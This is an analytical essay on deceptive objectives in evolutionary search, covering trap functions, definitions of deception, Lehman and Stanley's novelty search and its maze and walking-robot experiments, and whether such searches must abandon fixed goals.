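# Whether deceptive objectives force innovation-seeking systems to give up fixed goals

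## What are a deceptive objective and a fixed goal?

In search and optimisation, an objective is deceptive when the usual measure of progress towards it leads the searcher away from it. The idea comes from evolutionary computation, a branch of computer science that solves problems by imitating biological variation and selection. For years, researchers there treated deception as a property of some test problems and designed algorithms to cope with it. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) applied the idea more broadly, arguing that the more ambitious a goal is, the more likely it is that measuring closeness to the goal will lead a search astray, and that ignoring the goal sometimes works better.

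One might easily conclude from this that a system for making discoveries, including an AI system, should not have a fixed goal. Whether that follows depends largely on what "goal" and "fixed" mean, because each word has more than one sense, and one sense can apply without another.

### Search by variation and selection

The best-known method in the field is the genetic algorithm. *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?* (Forrest and Mitchell, 1993) describes its simplest form, which works on strings of 0s and 1s, each encoding a candidate such as a design or the settings of a robot's controller. The algorithm starts with a random population and scores each string. It makes several copies of high-scoring strings and discards low-scoring ones. Then it alters the copies by flipping single bits (mutation) or exchanging stretches between two parents (crossover), and repeats the process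 with the new strings.

The search signal is the number that determines which candidates the algorithm keeps and builds on. In ordinary optimisation it comes from an objective function, which scores how close a candidate is to the goal. The score might be how far a robot has walked, or how near it has come to the exit of a maze.

A search of this kind can stall at a local optimum, a candidate that no small change improves, although better ones exist elsewhere. To get further, it needs stepping stones, which are candidates from which it can later reach the goal or some other valuable result. This is a problem when the stepping stones score badly. Lehman and Stanley's example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart makes no progress. To get free, a person must first push them together, which seems to trap them more firmly. Someone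 who scored each move by how far the fingers had come out would reject that necessary first step.

### The trap function

Computer scientists have a miniature of the same predicament that allows exact counting. They call it the trap function, and *A Multifactorial Optimization Paradigm for Linkage Tree Genetic Algorithm* (2020) gives a common form of it. For a string of n bits, of which u are 1s:

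score = n, if u = n

score = n − 1 − u, otherwise

The best string is all 1s. Among all other strings, each additional 1 lowers the score by a point, so the second-best string is all 0s, which differs from the best string at every position.

Steepest ascent is a simple way to follow a score. It tries each possible one-bit flip, makes the one that raises the score most, and repeats until no flip raises it. Here is an example with four bits.

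| Number of 1s | How many strings | Score | Best single flip | Where the climb ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | none improves | 0000 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | remove the 1 | 0000 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | remove a 1 | 0000 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | add the last 1 | 1111 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | none improves | 1111 |

Steepest ascent therefore reaches 1111 from only 5 of the 16 starting strings, namely 1111 itself and its four neighbours. The other eleven lead to 0000, a local optimum. A search that changes one bit at a time can reach 1111 only through one of its neighbours, and these have the lowest score of all the strings.

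The same reasoning applies to longer strings. If exactly one bit is 0, the climber flips it and scores the full n points. If two or more bits are 0, adding a 1 lowers the score and removing one raises it, so the climber ends at all 0s. The climber therefore reaches all 1s from n + 1 of the 2^n possible starting strings, namely the string of all 1s and the n strings with a single 0. For n = 20, that is 21 out of 1,048,576, or about one in 50,000.

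A larger mutation could in principle escape from all 0s, but it would have to flip every bit at once, because the only string that scores higher differs in every bit. *Analyzing the Runtime of the Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) describes the same problem in a benchmark that chains many traps together, where once a block of bits has settled at its local optimum, only flipping the whole block improves it.

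### Two definitions of deception

David Goldberg, an early theorist of genetic algorithms, defined deception in 1987 with crossover in mind. According to the building blocks hypothesis, a genetic algorithm succeeds by finding small patterns of bits that do well on average and joining them into larger ones. As Lehman and Stanley report Goldberg's definition, a problem is deceptive if joining the small patterns does not lead to the best string. *Multimodal Deceptive Functions* (Deb, Horn and Goldberg, 1993) gives a formal test, which groups strings by their bits at certain positions and compares the groups' average scores. The grouping is deceptive if the group containing the misleading optimum has an average at least as high as any other group's.

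The four-bit trap meets this test. The eight strings that begin with 0 average 1.5 points, while the eight that begin with 1 average 1.125, even though they include 1111. Zeros also average higher at every other position, and when two or three bits are fixed, so an algorithm that joins the better blocks assembles 0000. In a two-bit trap, the correct block has the higher average, 1 against 0.5, and in a three-bit trap the averages tie. *Improving genetic algorithms performance via deterministic population shrinkage* (2024) likewise classifies its two-bit traps as not deceptive, its three-bit traps as intermediate, and its four-bit traps as deceptive.

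Lehman and Stanley replace this definition with a looser one, under which a problem is deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable amount of time. In a companion chapter, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), they add that the algorithm's representation, parameters and search operators must be reasonable too.

The definitions pick out different problems. The four-bit trap is deceptive by Goldberg's definition but hardly so by Lehman and Stanley's, since it is easy to check all 16 strings. The mismatch also occurs outside toy cases. Jones and Forrest's *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms* discusses technically deceptive problems that are easy and non-deceptive ones that are hard. Forrest and Mitchell likewise treat deception as one of several independent causes of failure.

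A weakness of the looser definition is that, taken literally, it counts every failure as deception, even when the score gives no direction at all. But Lehman and Stanley also describe a deceptive objective as "actively pointing the wrong way", which is a stronger claim than saying the search ran out of time.

Whether an objective is deceptive also depends on the algorithm, and the effect can be large. Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, used a 64-bit problem with eight blocks of eight bits and a reward for each block made up entirely of 1s. Adding a 1 never lowers this score, but often leaves it unchanged. Steepest ascent never found the best string within 256,000 evaluations. A genetic algorithm needed 61,334 on average, and a climber that flips one random bit at a time and keeps the change if the score doesn't fall needed 6,179. The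 objective was the same each time, and the last two methods differ from steepest ascent mainly because they can keep moving where the score is flat.

A sharper demonstration uses a mirror image of the trap, in which all 0s is the best string and, everywhere else, more 1s means a better score. Weise, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Fitness Assignment*, compared two algorithms that each hold a single string and mutate it. The ordinary one keeps the new string if its score is at least as good. On s bits it needs on the order of s^s evaluations. For 32 bits that is around 10^48, far more than the roughly 4.3 billion needed to try every possible string. The other algorithm keeps the new string if its score has occurred no more often than the old one's, regardless of which score is better. It needed 1,620 evaluations on average.

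That indifference makes the second algorithm slower when the score leads the right way. On a problem where the score counts the correct bits, it again needed 1,620 evaluations on average, roughly ten times the 160 or so that the ordinary algorithm needs by the formula that Weise and colleagues quote.

Whether an objective is deceptive also depends on the encoding. Suppose the candidates coded 1111 and 0001 in the four-bit trap swap codes. Every candidate keeps its score, but steepest ascent now finds the best one from 11 of the 16 starting points instead of 5. Lehman and Stanley prefer to blame the objective function, though they grant that representation and operators also shape the landscape. It seems safer to call an objective deceptive for a given kind of search when following its score leads that search away from the stepping stones to the objective.

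### Four things that "goal" can mean

Suppose a laboratory wants to cure a disease. The cure is its final goal, or terminal goal, which is what it is ultimately meant to achieve and values for its own sake. The laboratory may first look for a compound that blocks a certain enzyme. That compound is an intermediate target, pursued only because the laboratory expects it to help with the cure. Every week the chemists rank their compounds by a simulated binding score and develop the top few, so the binding score is their search signal. A clinical trial is the success test, which checks whether a candidate achieves the goal and may or may not also guide the search. The chemists could change the search signal every week, or stop targeting the enzyme, and still want the same cure and run the same trial.

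In ordinary optimisation, the objective function is both the search signal and the success test, which blurs these distinctions. They are easy to separate in the trap function. The final goal is the string 1111, and there is no intermediate target. The trap score is a faultless success test, since only 1111 gets four points. If we keep that test but use the number of 1s to choose each step, steepest ascent reaches 1111 from all 16 starting strings. For strings of length n, it reaches the all-1s string from all 2^n starting strings in at most n steps. Only the search signal has changed, so the trap score must cause the search to fail only through its use as the search signal.

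Someone who knew to count the 1s would already know the answer, so the substitution identifies the fault but isn't a usable repair. The rule that Weise and colleagues tested is closer to a usable repair because it doesn't require knowing where the best string is.

Lehman and Stanley propose novelty search, which rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones and gives no reward for closeness to the goal. It requires a behaviour description, which is the set of measurements used to compare candidates. For a robot in a maze, this might be the place where it ends up. Novelty search also requires an archive of earlier candidates, which it uses to measure novelty. Other methods draw starting points for further search from their archives. Lehman and Stanley note that one still has to check each candidate against the goal's criteria to know when to stop, so the goal remains a test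 of success even though it doesn't guide the search.

A goal is fixed if it stays the same whatever the search finds. One part of a system can be fixed while another changes. In novelty search, the signal changes as the archive grows, because behaviour that was once new no longer is, but the final check stays the same. A fixed goal doesn't have to be specific, since "find something valuable" can be as permanent as "find 1111".

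### Three possible conclusions

In their companion chapter, Lehman and Stanley ask whether ignoring the ultimate objective, or even searching with no explicit objective, might sometimes be the better way to make discoveries. These are different proposals, and intermediate positions are possible.

The narrow conclusion is to change the search signal and the intermediate targets but keep the final goal. The laboratory would stop ranking compounds by binding score, and perhaps stop targeting the enzyme, but it would still look for the cure. The middle conclusion is to replace the specific final goal with a broader fixed one, such as finding something valuable. The laboratory would then count a good pesticide as a success. The strong conclusion is to have no fixed goal at any level, so that even the standard of what is valuable may change as the work proceeds.

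Each of these conclusions needs different evidence. For the narrow conclusion, it is enough to show that scores of closeness mislead and that some other signal does better. The middle conclusion requires evidence that a specific final goal does harm even when nobody uses it to rank candidates, for instance because the chemists throw away useful compounds that do nothing for their disease. The strong conclusion requires similar evidence against broad goals, and a standard for judging whether a search without any fixed goal has done better. The trap function can't help us decide between the three, because it contains only one thing worth finding.

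## How does the argument against objectives run?

The argument against objectives developed over seven years, in a conference paper, a journal article, a book chapter and finally a popular book. Its conclusions were at first about training simulated robots, but came to cover school policy, research funding and career choice as well.

### How the claims grew

The argument begins in 2008, when Lehman and Stanley introduced novelty search in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*. They were writing for artificial life researchers, who build simulated worlds in the hope that evolution inside them will keep producing new forms, as it has on Earth. They wanted to apply the same idea to machine learning, where programmers usually reward progress towards a goal. They claimed only, as a rule of thumb, that the more ambitious the goal, the more likely local optima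 are to deceive the search. Their evidence came from one task, steering a simulated robot through two mazes, where novelty search did better than a search that rewarded closeness to the exit.

In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley added a second task, a two-legged robot learning to walk. They also made the stronger claim that deception may be unavoidable for certain objective functions, whatever the search algorithm. In the companion chapter of the same year, they turned the rule of thumb into a general hypothesis, "Most ambitious objectives do not illuminate a path to themselves", and drew support for it from natural evolution, technology, mathematics and art.

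Stanley and Lehman's *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) extended the argument beyond computer science. The publisher's summary mentions science funding and children's education, and says that society has become obsessed with objectives. In *Novelty Wins, “Straight Toward Objective” Loses!* (2015), the mathematician Reuben Hersh quotes the book's boldest passage, which says that the greatest achievements become less likely when people make them objectives, and that the best way to achieve greatness "is to have no objective at all". Stanley and Lehman apply this to happiness as well. In 2011 they had asked only whether ignoring the objective might *sometimes* be the better approach.

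The argument's scope grew faster than its evidence. In a 2015 review of *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, published under the same title, the evolutionary biologist Harold de Vladar found its step from a simple computer model to big social questions one-sided and exaggerated, though he thought the book largely right.

### The premises

The argument in the 2011 chapter comes to this:

1. The stepping stones to a goal need not resemble the goal.
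2. An objective function typically rewards resemblance to the goal, so it can pass over the stepping stones.
3. The more ambitious the goal, the less its score tells the search about which way to go.
4. Processes that keep innovating, such as natural evolution, technology, mathematics and art, have no single fixed goal.

From these premises Lehman and Stanley infer that a search for ambitious things may do better without a fixed objective.

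The argument's point about resemblance comes from John Stuart Mill, who thought it a fallacy to expect a cause to resemble its effect. The argument's own example is that humans look very little like their flatworm ancestors. Mill was right that we shouldn't assume a likeness, but it doesn't follow that causes usually look unlike their effects, and the argument needs something close to that for ambitious goals.

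Lehman and Stanley also say that Mill's fallacy is the foundation of typical fitness functions (the field's name for objective functions). That is fair for a score such as the straight-line distance to the exit of a maze. But a score doesn't have to measure resemblance. If we scored each robot by the length of corridor it still had to walk, a dead end right beside the exit would score badly, and a spot far from the exit would score well if it lay near the end of the route. Stepping stones do well on a score like this whatever they look like, but computing it requires a map. So the premise holds for the scores people can write down when they don't know the route, and the problem comes as much from not knowing the route as from having a goal.

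Some readers have replied that a searcher can keep the goal and search more cleverly. A commenter on the forum review *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* suggests A*, a route-finding method that adds the distance already covered to an estimate of the distance left and always extends the route with the lowest total. In a maze, A* aims at the exit throughout and backs out of dead ends. On The Jim Rutt Show's podcast episode *Ken Stanley on Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Rutt pointed out that marking visited junctions is enough to solve a maze. Stanley answered that the maze is only a metaphor for problems with perhaps a million dimensions, where the searcher knows nothing about the space.

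That answer is partly convincing, since nobody has a map of the steps that lead to a cure for cancer. But it also counts against novelty search, which needs prior knowledge too, because someone has to choose the behaviour description. Lehman and Stanley say in the chapter that the measure of novelty, like a fitness function, must suit the domain.

An obvious objection to the premise about evolution and culture is that organisms do have a goal, which is to reproduce. Lehman and Stanley reply that large, complex organisms reproduce more slowly and less efficiently than single cells, so by that measure most of what people call progress in evolution was a step backwards. The blogger kingcnut, in *Review Essay* (2026), notes that Lehman and Stanley's book treats survival and reproduction as a constraint on every creature, not as an objective. Here Lehman and Stanley rely on a view in biology that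 they call controversial, that selection is not the main cause of growing complexity.

Human culture is a harder case for Lehman and Stanley. They say that mathematics, art and technology advance through "diverse and conflicting individual objectives" together with luck. So a field contains thousands of individual goals but no single overall goal. One mathematician may spend thirty years on one conjecture, and a laboratory may look for one cure. Nothing in the premise suggests that the field would do better if they gave up those goals. To apply the premise to a single searcher, Lehman and Stanley would need a reason to compare that searcher with the whole field instead of with one of its members.

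The argument's examples also suffer from selection bias. Evolution and mathematics come to mind because they have produced so much, while processes without a goal that produced little are easy to forget. Lehman and Stanley's *Abandoning Objectives* describes several. In Tierra, self-copying programs compete for resources on a virtual computer, with no aim beyond surviving and reproducing. Tierra and similar systems all struggle to keep producing novelty. In PolyWorld, where simulated creatures flock and forage, innovation eventually appears to slow down. Lacking a fixed goal is evidently not enough to keep a process inventive, and a list of successes can't show whether it is necessary.

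### Can anyone say in advance which goals are ambitious?

The argument depends most on the premise that ambition makes a score less informative, because this premise separates the goals we should drop from those we may keep. The premise may also be true by definition. Stanley told The Jim Rutt Show that all hard problems are in effect deceptive, since otherwise nobody would call them hard. kingcnut reports much the same reasoning from the book, that a goal wouldn't be ambitious if we could see an easy path to it.

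If "ambitious" just means that measuring progress misleads us, then ambitious goals are deceptive by definition, and we could identify them only by watching people fail to reach them. The looser definition of deception from 2011, under which almost any failure counts, makes the argument even more circular. De Vladar seems to have this in mind when he remarks that the thesis is hard to argue against because there are always stepping stones of some kind.

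Hard problems need not be deceptive in the ordinary sense. A lock with a random ten-digit code is hard to open, but it gives no score that could mislead a search. Searching for novelty wouldn't help either. A goal can also be distant without being deceptive. A search might need a million single-bit steps to reach a string of all 1s, but the count of 1s guides each step.

Lehman and Stanley used a better definition of ambition in their chapter's experiment. They graded randomly generated mazes by the length of the shortest route from start to exit, which anyone can measure before a search begins. This makes the link between ambition and failure testable in mazes. Both the search that rewarded closeness to the exit and novelty search did worse on longer routes, which is evidence against pursuing specific distant goals with either method.

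Nobody can measure the shortest route outside mazes. In the interview, Stanley offers a rougher criterion, which is that an objective becomes a problem when we don't know the stepping stones that lead to it, as with curing cancer or creating AI. We can at least apply this criterion in advance. We could ask specialists to list the steps they think remain toward each goal, wait some years, and see whether aiming at the goal worked better where the list had been complete.

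The criterion also helps with the moon landings, which kingcnut raises as a counterexample because NASA set a hugely ambitious objective and met it. kingcnut's answer is that engineers could break much of the programme down into known kinds of problem, whereas nobody could have done so in 1865, when Jules Verne imagined firing people into space from a giant cannon. On this account, a goal is ambitious only relative to what people know at a given date. That makes the premise testable, but it also makes landing on the moon a fairly modest objective by the 1960s, which most people would not call it. It is also no longer obvious which of today's grand projects the argument counts against.

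### The dilemma

In the chapter, Lehman and Stanley also argue that a process that goes on innovating should have no final goal, because any single fixed goal would end innovation. If the goal were deceptive, the search would reach a point where progress effectively halts. If it were not deceptive enough to do that, innovation would cease once the search had met the goal. We can call these cases the deception horn and the completion horn.

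The deception side of the dilemma depends on the chapter's unstated assumption that the goal also guides the search. A deceptive goal stops a search that ranks candidates by closeness to the goal, but not one that ranks them in some other way and uses the goal only to test for success, as in the trap function example.

Novelty search itself is the best counterexample to the claim that deceptive objectives force a system to give up fixed goals. In the maze experiments, the exit never moves, and a run counts as a success only if a robot reaches it. The goal is therefore fixed, and the search continues even though the score for that goal is deceptive.

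Lehman and Stanley could reasonably answer that the exit is the experimenters' goal and that the search itself has none. But the whole system, including the experimenters, has a fixed goal and does not get stuck. The argument from deception can therefore show at most that the goal should stay out of the part that chooses the next step. Stanley's own definition supports this reading. He told The Jim Rutt Show that by an objective he means a specific goal together with a measurement of progress towards it, so the argument does not apply to a goal that nobody uses to measure progress.

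A more practical defence would be that people who hold a goal can't resist measuring progress against it. A funder who wants a cure will ask for progress reports, and Hersh complains that goal-directed, "practical" proposals get most of the money. This tendency is real, and the attack on it is perhaps the most useful part of the 2015 book. But institutions could change this behaviour while keeping their goals.

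The completion horn depends on the kind of goal. Lehman and Stanley have in mind a point or set of points in the search space, such as the best string or a robot that reaches the exit, and a search can reach such a goal and finish. Other goals, such as better understanding, have no such end. A physicist who explains one phenomenon has not completed the aim of understanding nature, and will probably have found new things to explain.

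A fixed goal escapes the dilemma if nobody can complete it and nobody uses it as the search signal. One might object that an unending aim such as understanding still falls on the deception horn, because we would have to measure it somehow, perhaps by counting citations, and the count could mislead us. But as in the earlier reply, a misleading count would halt progress only if we used it to choose what to do next.

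Novelty search is nearly an example of an unending aim too. The rule "reward whatever differs from what came before" never changes, and no discovery satisfies it permanently. In 2008 Lehman and Stanley called this an objective, describing a search with "no objective other than continually finding novel behaviors". In the chapter they reject the label, arguing that objectives specify where in the space the search should go, whereas novelty favours no region and depends on what the search has already encountered. This is a good distinction between goals that name a destination and goals that don't, but it leaves open whether a goal of the second kind can be fixed.

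If a laboratory is looking for a cure and finds it, it has succeeded and can stop. The completion horn, in which innovation ceases once the goal is reached, describes a loss only for somebody who wants innovation to continue, and wanting that is itself a broad and permanent goal. The horn is therefore an objection to specific final goals that relies on a broader one. It supports the middle conclusion, but not the conclusion that a system should have no fixed goal at any level.

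### Two claims that the book runs together

The passage Hersh quotes moves without a break from the claim that ignoring a goal can help us reach it to the claim that ignoring goals brings us valuable things nobody had specified. The difference is easy to miss because both claims are reasons to ignore goals.

The clearest example of the claim about reaching the same goal is in the 2008 paper, where Lehman and Stanley imagine evolving a checkers program from scratch against a world-class opponent. The early programs always lose completely, so they all get the same score for winning. A search could instead reward losing in new ways, and as it used up the ways of losing, it would eventually find a way to win. Winning is still the goal, and it is how they would know whether the method had worked. The two searches are easy to compare by giving each the same budget and counting how often it wins.

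The claim about unspecified discoveries is different because no test of success exists beforehand. Someone has to judge what the results are worth, and novelty is a poor guide to that. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley point out that long after one maze robot had reached the exit, novelty search could keep producing new ones that each ended up in a slightly different place, and that a human observer would find this underwhelming. In the book they turn to interestingness, which Stanley describes in the interview as a subjective human judgement that institutions are wrong to distrust. Hersh adds another criterion, importance to human life or to theory. A fair comparison would also have to count the unplanned discoveries of people who were pursuing a goal.

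Lehman and Stanley separated the two claims more clearly in their 2011 chapter. They call the idea that we might reach our objectives by searching for something else only a "narrow interpretation" of their results. They think a trade-off may be more fundamental: we can push a search towards something specific and not too ambitious, or we can let it discover many interesting things that nobody anticipated or even necessarily wanted. They accept the downside that perhaps nobody can purposefully drive a search to our most ambitious objectives.

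If that is right, the two claims are in tension. According to the first, the laboratory will get its cure by an indirect route. Under the trade-off, the laboratory should expect a variety of good things but shouldn't count on the cure being among them. kingcnut sees a similar difficulty for novelty search, whose chance of finding any particular thing falls as the space gets larger.

Readers have drawn different lessons. A reviewer of *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) on a University of York site treats the book as a plea for more exploration in management, research and education. The reviewer compares the situation to being lost in a hedge maze, where someone must turn away from the exit sign for a while but still wants to get out. Hersh, too, recommends looking for the new and interesting as the more *practical* way to tackle cancer or poverty. Matuschak, in his notes on the book,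 draws the opposite lesson, that anyone who follows interestingness has to give up all sense of control over the destination.

In his summary for the University of Central Florida, where he then taught, Stanley said that our greatest achievements did not come from having them as the original objective. Even if that is true of every great achievement, it doesn't settle whether aiming at them does harm. We would also need to know how many people aimed at such achievements, how many didn't, and how often each group produced them.

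The claim about reaching the same goal supports only the narrow conclusion, which keeps the final goal, because the benefit it describes is reaching that goal. The claim about unspecified finds would support the middle conclusion if a broad aim yielded more of value than a specific one. It would lend some support to the strong conclusion only if the standard of value also changed. kingcnut gives some reason to think it might, citing studies in which people with more exposure to art prefer more abstract work. But if the standard changes, we need a further reason to call the new finds better, and a search with no fixed goal at any level provides none.

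### The limits that Lehman and Stanley set

Lehman and Stanley qualify their argument more than their book's subtitle, *The Myth of the Objective*, would suggest. *Abandoning Objectives* warns against concluding that novelty search is "better" than searching for the objective. Lehman and Stanley argue that many kinds of information can guide a search and that their field has relied on just one. They accept that no method is immune to every problem. They also suggest using novelty search to find rough solutions and then an objective function to refine them, which would make the goal a search signal again in the final stage.

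The 2008 paper and *Abandoning Objectives* both end with a slogan that is also more conservative than it sounds: "To achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them." Anyone who follows this advice has highest goals and hopes to achieve them. Without those goals, the advice would have no purpose and no one could tell whether it had worked. The slogan therefore fits the narrow conclusion, and the book's phrase "no objective at all" goes well beyond that.

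The most important limit on the argument is that it exempts modest goals. Hersh quotes the authors as saying that objectives are "well and good when they are sufficiently modest". Stanley explained to The Jim Rutt Show that this means goals about one stepping stone away, such as making lunch or upgrading a company's software, and that only a crank would tell people to give up objectives altogether. Rutt, a former entrepreneur, thought one step was too strict. He said a business can look a few steps ahead, and he advises founders to combine existing technologies with exactly one new thing.

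Stepping stones accumulate, so a goal that is hopeless today may be one step away in thirty years and then qualify for the exemption. The book doesn't dwell on this consequence. Rutt suggested that by about 1940 a computer was only a few moves off, and the war gave people a reason to make them. Nobody had to hold that goal for centuries beforehand, since people could form it once it came within reach, and this much fits the book's argument well. A disease is different because people want the cure from the start. A laboratory that follows whatever looks interesting can still check from time to time whether the cure has become a modest goal, but only if it hasn't given the cure up.

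## What did the maze and walking experiments show?

The evidence that a search can reach a goal better by ignoring it comes mainly from experiments with simulated robots. These experiments compare searches that have the same goal but different search signals, so they show how much the signal contributes to a search's failure. Novelty search won the best-known comparisons by a wide margin, but it did badly in some variations, which are more useful for understanding why it works.

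### How novelty search works

Lehman and Stanley took an ordinary evolutionary algorithm and replaced its objective function with a measure of novelty. The algorithm was NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which evolves neural networks, starting with small ones and gradually adding nodes and connections. Each network controls one robot, and the search goes through these steps:

1. Run the robot for a fixed time and record its behaviour description. In the mazes, this is the place where it ends up.
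2. Find the k behaviours most like it, both in the current population and in the archive. Lehman and Stanley set k to 15.
3. Average the distances to those k neighbours. The result is the robot's novelty.
4. If the novelty is above a threshold, add the behaviour to the archive.
5. Check whether the robot has achieved the goal, and stop if it has.
6. Otherwise, let the most novel robots reproduce with small changes, and start again.

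In symbols, if μ₁ to μₖ are the nearest neighbours of a robot x:

novelty(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

Suppose k is 2 and robots are exploring a long corridor, where earlier ones stopped after 2, 3 and 4 metres. The exit is behind the side wall at the 5-metre mark, and the only way round starts at the far end, 10 metres along. A robot that stops at 3.5 metres is half a metre from each of its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 0.5. One that stops at 10 metres is 6 and 7 metres from its nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 6.5. Scoring by closeness to the exit would rank the robot at 3.5 metres higher, while novelty search ranks the one that has found the way round higher. After a few more robots have stopped at the far end, that place is no longer novel, and robots are rewarded for reaching places beyond it.

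The archive makes the search less likely to repeat earlier behaviors, but it doesn't have to keep every entry. When Lehman and Stanley limited it to 250 entries and overwrote the oldest, novelty search still solved their harder maze in all 40 runs.

### The two mazes

Lehman and Stanley drew two mazes with dead ends that lead towards the exit. In the medium maze, the robot has to weave past them along a difficult route. In the hard maze, it first has to move well away from the exit. A robot counted as successful if it finished within five units of the exit.

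The fitness-based search scored each robot on the objective, measured by how close to the exit it finished. Apart from the score, it was identical to novelty search. A third version gave every robot a random score. Each method had 40 runs per maze, with up to 250,000 robot attempts, or evaluations, per run.

| Search signal | Medium maze, runs solved | Medium maze, average evaluations | Hard maze, runs solved |
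|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | not given | 4 of 40 |

A later passage in the same paper lists 4 successes for fitness-based search in the hard maze instead of 3, but this doesn't change the comparison. In that maze, favoring closeness to the exit worked no better than choosing at random.

In the medium maze, fitness-based search always succeeded, while random selection failed about half the time. Closeness to the exit was therefore a useful signal there, though following it was slower than searching for novelty. Runs also varied greatly in length. The standard deviation for novelty search was 20,447 evaluations, which is more than its average.

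### The walking robot

Because novelty search might simply suit mazes, Lehman and Stanley also tested it on a two-legged robot that had to walk as far as possible in 15 simulated seconds. An attempt ended early if the robot fell. The network controlling the robot had only two inputs, one for whether each foot was touching the ground, and nothing in the set-up encouraged a regular stride. Early robots all fall over, and selecting for distance can favour one that falls furthest forward over one that swings its legs rhythmically but falls sooner, even though walking requires rhythm.

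Across 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 for the fitness-based search. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, and the best from the fitness-based search walked 6.8. About 80% of the novelty runs produced a rhythmic gait, while more than 40% of the fitness-based runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps.

The difference in averages is statistically significant but much less pronounced than in the hard maze. Novelty search was also less consistent, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres against 1.04.

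The two searches also used different information. The behaviour description recorded the robot's position at every second, while the fitness score used only the start and the finish. Lehman and Stanley reply that including the intermediate positions in a fitness score would have favoured a particular style of walking. That seems right, but it means the walking experiment can't separate the benefit of ignoring the goal from the benefit of a more detailed description.

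### How much depends on the behaviour description?

One variation on the hard maze comes close to separating the two. Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its fitness value, its distance from the exit. Novelty search then had the same information as fitness-based search but rewarded unusual distances instead of short ones. It solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs.

With the same information, rewarding difference instead of closeness to the goal raised the number of successes from 3 or 4 to 11. Describing robots by where they finished raised it to 39. The two changes may reinforce each other, so these gains don't measure exactly how much each contributed. But most of the improvement appeared only when the experimenters supplied a good description, so it would be misleading to credit all of it to ignoring the goal.

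Distance from the exit is a poor description of a robot's behavior because it treats all robots at the same distance as alike. If one of them is stuck in a dead end and another is halfway along the true route, the second no longer counts as new once the first has been found.

Novelty search can also fail when the description of behavior is good. Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, so that robots could wander into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs and the fitness-based search in 2 of 100, a difference that is not statistically significant. A robot outside the maze can always finish somewhere new by heading in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about corridors.

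Novelty search can be thought of, roughly, as spreading its attempts evenly over the possible behaviours. The finishing points in Lehman and Stanley's enclosed mazes were fairly evenly spread. If the spread is even, any one robot's chance of success depends on what fraction of the reachable space lies near the exit. Walls keep that fraction reasonably large by limiting the space to explore, which would otherwise keep growing while the target stayed the same size.

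Lehman and Stanley rightly point out that fitness-based search did no better in the maze without outer walls, so it isn't a dependable fallback. Still, the result is a problem for the wider argument, because the vast, unmapped problems Stanley has in mind may well be unbounded too.

The amount of detail in a robot's description matters less to novelty search than which robots the description treats as alike. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot by 200 positions along its path (400 numbers), the search did about as well as before. It also worked with very crude descriptions. They divided the maze into grids and treated all robots that finished in the same square as identical. A four-by-four grid, which recognises only 16 behaviours, gave the worst result. The search then needed 117,107 evaluations on average, about three times as many as with exact positions.

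Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, made this idea precise. They consider a candidate's prospects, which they define as the probability that its descendants will have a given fitness after a given number of generations. To keep the definition manageable, they assume that descendants arise by mutation alone. Any two candidates can then have the same or different behaviour descriptions, and the same or different prospects:

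| | Same prospects | Different prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Different descriptions | The search explores both, which wastes effort | The search can tell them apart, but has more behaviours to explore |
| Same description | The search saves effort and loses nothing | The search may overlook the more promising one |

Kistemaker and Whiteson derived two hypotheses from this. The first is that merging the descriptions of candidates with the same prospects should make the search more efficient. The second is that merging candidates with different prospects can help only if it also brings together some whose descriptions were very different but whose prospects were similar. They report substantial support for both hypotheses from an artificial problem and several deceptive mazes, including the two Lehman and Stanley drew.

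Nobody can use this explanation as a method, because anyone who could calculate every candidate's prospects would already know which candidate was best. But it implies that whether a behaviour description is good depends on the goal, since prospects depend on fitness and fitness depends on the goal.

### Mazes that nobody drew by hand

In a companion chapter, Lehman and Stanley ran an experiment on 360 randomly generated mazes. This answers much of a possible objection to their two original mazes, that they drew them to mislead a search for the exit and so the fitness-based search was bound to fail. They made each random maze by repeatedly dividing an empty area with a wall and leaving one randomly placed gap in each wall, and they also chose the start and exit at random. There were four mazes for each length of shortest route, from 10 to 100.

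The search also evolved small computer programs instead of neural networks. These programs could move forward, turn, and detect a wall ahead or the general direction of the exit. Each method had ten runs per maze. Novelty search solved significantly more of the mazes than either fitness-based search or random selection, and it made better use of extra generations. Its advantage therefore doesn't depend on the two hand-drawn mazes or on NEAT.

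In the same experiment, the length of the shortest route accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in success for every method, and no method reliably solved more than a few mazes with routes longer than 80. Novelty search extends the range of goals that a search can reach in these mazes, but not to the most distant ones.

### What happens if the goal's score stops misleading?

In the hard maze, we can't tell whether the fitness-based search failed because it pursued the exit or because straight-line distance is a bad measure of progress. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2013) later tested this directly by repeating both mazes, with 30 runs per method, and adding a score for progress along the true route. A robot earned a point for each invisible waypoint it reached on that route, and part of a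 point for approaching the next one.

In another version, people guided the search. Six volunteers who knew the field looked at the paths of a dozen robots at a time and picked the promising ones. They could then ask for ordinary offspring, for a short burst of novelty search starting from their choices, or for a search that optimised closeness to the exit.

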